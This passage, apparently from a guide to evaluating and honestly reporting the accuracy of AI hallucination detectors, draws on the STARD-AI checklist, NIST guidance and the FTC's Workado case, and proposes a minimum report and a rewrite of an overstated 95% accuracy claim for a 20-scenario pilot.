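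The definition of "severe" can matter just as much. If one hallucination in 50 is severe, a severe rate of 1 in 100,000 implies an overall rate of 1 in 2,000, or 2,700 hallucinations in those 5.4 million summaries. The unit matters too. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is about one per 5,000 summaries.

### What medical researchers report

The Workado order relies on "standards generally accepted" in the field, but such standards are hard to identify for this kind of product. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the evidence standards for AI performance claims as still in development.

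Medicine has a model to copy in STARD, a checklist that many journals have expected studies of diagnostic tests to follow since 2003. Its 2015 version has 30 items, and more than 300 journals endorse it, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version for tests that use AI, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised, and more than 240 people took part in agreeing on them.

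Most of the checklist applies to hallucination detectors with only minor changes in wording. Researchers who follow it state what the test is for and whether their cases were a consecutive series, a random sample or whatever was available. They describe how they obtained the reference labels and why they chose that method. They also report which thresholds they fixed in advance, the two-by-two table of verdicts against reference labels, intervals for their accuracy figures, and how accuracy differs between groups.

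They also state whether the people who assigned the labels could see the detector's results. Labellers who know that the detector flagged a question may keep looking for a problem until they find one. In the earlier example with 12 disputed cases, this alone could change the detector's measured accuracy by up to six points.

*AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* adapts the list for a planned audit of commercial programs that detect AI-written text. The audit's human-written papers date from 1995 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the label "human" is very reliable. The audit's registration form, *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing*, fixes the main comparison and the statistical test before any data collection, and requires a date and a reason for every later change.

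That audit mainly concerns differences between groups of writers, which the company should also check. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of sound questions from native speakers of the assistant's language and 8% of those from other staff. If other staff write a fifth of the sound questions, the overall false-alarm rate is 3.2%, which looks harmless, but half of the false alarms are on their questions.

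A few medical reporting items don't carry over directly. The AUDIT-AI checklist marks adverse events as not applicable, because scoring a document can't injure a patient as a biopsy can. Treatment given between the test and the reference examination has no direct counterpart either, although a company should record whether anyone edited the documents before the labellers saw them. The checklist also drops severity of disease, but a report on a hallucination detector should include the equivalent. The detector's positive cases range from obvious to subtle, which makes it closer in this respect to a medical test than to a detector of AI-written text.

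STARD-AI also has no item that specifically requires the score of a simple baseline, such as a rule based on answer length, or the number of detector versions the team tried. A detector report should include both, because shortcuts and repeated attempts often inflate results.

Completing a checklist doesn't make a study good, and the EQUATOR Network warns against using STARD to judge a study's design. The company could satisfy those items by truthfully reporting that its developers wrote all the cases, chose the threshold afterwards and labelled everything, though readers would at least know to ignore the 95% figure.

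### Official guidance in 2026

Several public bodies published guidance on AI evaluation in general in 2026, but none of it is a reporting standard for hallucination detectors. The closest is a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. A company could use much of it, but the draft is about measuring what a model can do. According to a second NIST publication, *New Report*, which deals with statistics, common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

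In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends comparing automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample, and matching the test to real conditions of use. It doesn't cover how to build a test or how to interpret the results, the two things a company with its own detector most needs to explain.

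### A minimum report

The table below combines the medical items, the FTC's list of records, and the problems described in earlier sections. It applies to any published accuracy figure, even one from a small test.

| Item | What to state | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the detector judges, for whom, and what happens after a flag | Advertising a result from a different kind of text |
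| Definition | What counts as a positive case, with borderline examples | Reading "finds missing facts" as "finds false answers" |
| Version | Detector, underlying model, prompt and test date | Crediting a new version with an old result |
| Source of cases | Who wrote or collected them, from where and when, and which cases were left out | Counting only easy cases |
| Reference labels | Who assigned them, how often people agreed, and how many cases stayed disputed; for an LLM judge, its error rates against people | Marking the detector against wrong labels |
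| Blinding | Whether labellers saw the detector's verdicts | Labels that drift towards the detector |
| Separation | How the team kept test cases out of development, and how many versions it tried | Tuning on the test, or reporting a lucky winner |
| Threshold | Its value, and whether the team fixed it before the test | Picking the best threshold afterwards |
| Two-by-two table | All four counts, plus cases without a verdict | Hiding misses behind a good average |
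| Intervals | A 95% interval for each rate, allowing for related cases | Mistaking luck for accuracy |
| Base rate | The share of positives in the test and in real use, with precision at the real rate | Expecting the test's precision in daily use |
| Categories and groups | Counts for each, including the worst | A strong category covering for a weak one |
| Simple baselines | Scores of a text-only classifier, a length rule and a category rule | Rewarding shortcuts |

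A team should write "unknown" for anything it doesn't know. For example, if the company has never labelled any of its logs, the team should enter "unknown" for the real base rate, so readers can see that nobody can calculate how many of the flags will be correct.

A report in this form fits on two pages. The case-by-case verdicts should go with it if the documents aren't confidential.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

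How much a developer can claim depends mostly on where the cases came from.

| Evidence | Cases | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few dozen, written by hand or picked for convenience | Which failures turned up, as counts, with no accuracy figure |
| Internal validation | A random sample of the developer's own real inputs, unseen until the detector is finished | Sensitivity, specificity and precision, with intervals, for those inputs in that period |
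| External validation | Cases that someone else chose, from the setting named in the claim | The same figures for that setting |

The company could have reached the middle row with the sample of logged questions described earlier. It could then write: "Among questions that staff sent between September and November, the detector caught an estimated 60% of bad inputs (95% interval 48–72%), and 70% of its flags were correct (65–75%)."

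The same sample shows why the announcement needs more than an accuracy figure. Of the 10,000 logged questions, the detector correctly flagged an estimated 420 and correctly left 9,120 alone, so its accuracy in real use is 9,540/10,000, or about 95%. A proper random sample would therefore support the company's original slogan, even though the detector misses 40% of bad inputs.

An internal validation is enough if the company uses the detector only on its own staff's questions. If it sells the detector to a law firm, the figures from the company's logs are weak evidence of how accurate the detector will be there, because detectors often lose accuracy when the documents or questions change. The law firm should draw a sample from its own logs, have its own people label it, and run the finished detector with the threshold already set. The developer shouldn't see the cases until the test is complete.

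Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran an outside test of this kind on detectors of AI-written text. They compared how well the detectors performed under a user-set cap on one type of error. With false alarms capped at 0.5%, only Pangram stayed under the cap and still caught AI text reliably. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 human-written texts without a single false alarm.

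NIST has begun to offer something similar for AI models. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will grade models on private data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it is starting with models that handle both images and text. A company with a hallucination detector therefore still has to find its own outside tester.

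An outside test supports a claim only about the setting it covers. Workado's 98.3% figure came from cases the company hadn't chosen, and it could honestly have advertised that figure for research abstracts written by people or ChatGPT. Instead, its claim covered four AI systems and every kind of writing.

### Rewriting the 95% claim

The company's 20 scenarios are a pilot. Assuming that the labels are right and that the developers had already run the detector on these scenarios while improving it, this statement would be accurate:

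> Our developers wrote 20 scenarios to test the detector. It flagged all 5 in which the documents lacked the necessary fact, and 4 of the 5 in which documents conflicted. It flagged none of the 10 sound scenarios. The developers decided the correct verdicts themselves and had seen the detector's earlier results on these scenarios. We have not yet measured how often it misses problems in real questions from staff.

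The statement gives counts because readers might apply a percentage to their own questions. "4 of the 5" also shows how small the test was, which "80% of conflicts" would hide. The statement omits the 95% intervals because they assume the cases were drawn at random and would make the pilot look like a survey.

The company should add a sentence describing the conflict that the detector missed. If employees know that the assistant overlooked a clash between a limit in the travel policy and an expense claim in the onboarding guide, they can check for that themselves. They can't work out what to check from the detector's 95% accuracy alone.

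A shorter version is enough for a slide or product page: "In a first trial on 20 scenarios we wrote ourselves, the detector caught 9 of 10 problems and raised no false alarms. We haven't tested it on real questions yet."

### The cost for small teams

Small teams can reasonably object that they don't have the resources for all this. Even in medicine, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. Labelling takes far longer than the paperwork. If two people each spend two minutes on every question, the random sample of 2,780 questions in the earlier example takes 185 person-hours. Even the screened sample of 1,000 takes 67, which is a lot for a team of three.

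But the team can avoid spending those hours by making a smaller claim. The rewritten statement above needs no new cases, outside tester or statistics. The developers already know who wrote the scenarios, who labelled them and what the detector got wrong. They can complete most of the minimum report in an afternoon and mark the rest as unknown.

However, a narrower claim can lose sales. A buyer who sees "9 of 10 problems in a first trial" beside a competitor's "98% accurate" may well choose the competitor. The team can't fix that alone, which is a good argument for enforcement. When the FTC announced the Workado case, its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

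Describing a pilot carefully doesn't show that the detector is good enough to use. A team that has run only a pilot can still switch the detector on for questions about hotel limits, where the risk is small. If the assistant also answers questions about chemical spills, the team needs to run the larger test or keep a person checking those answers, even if it never publishes a figure.
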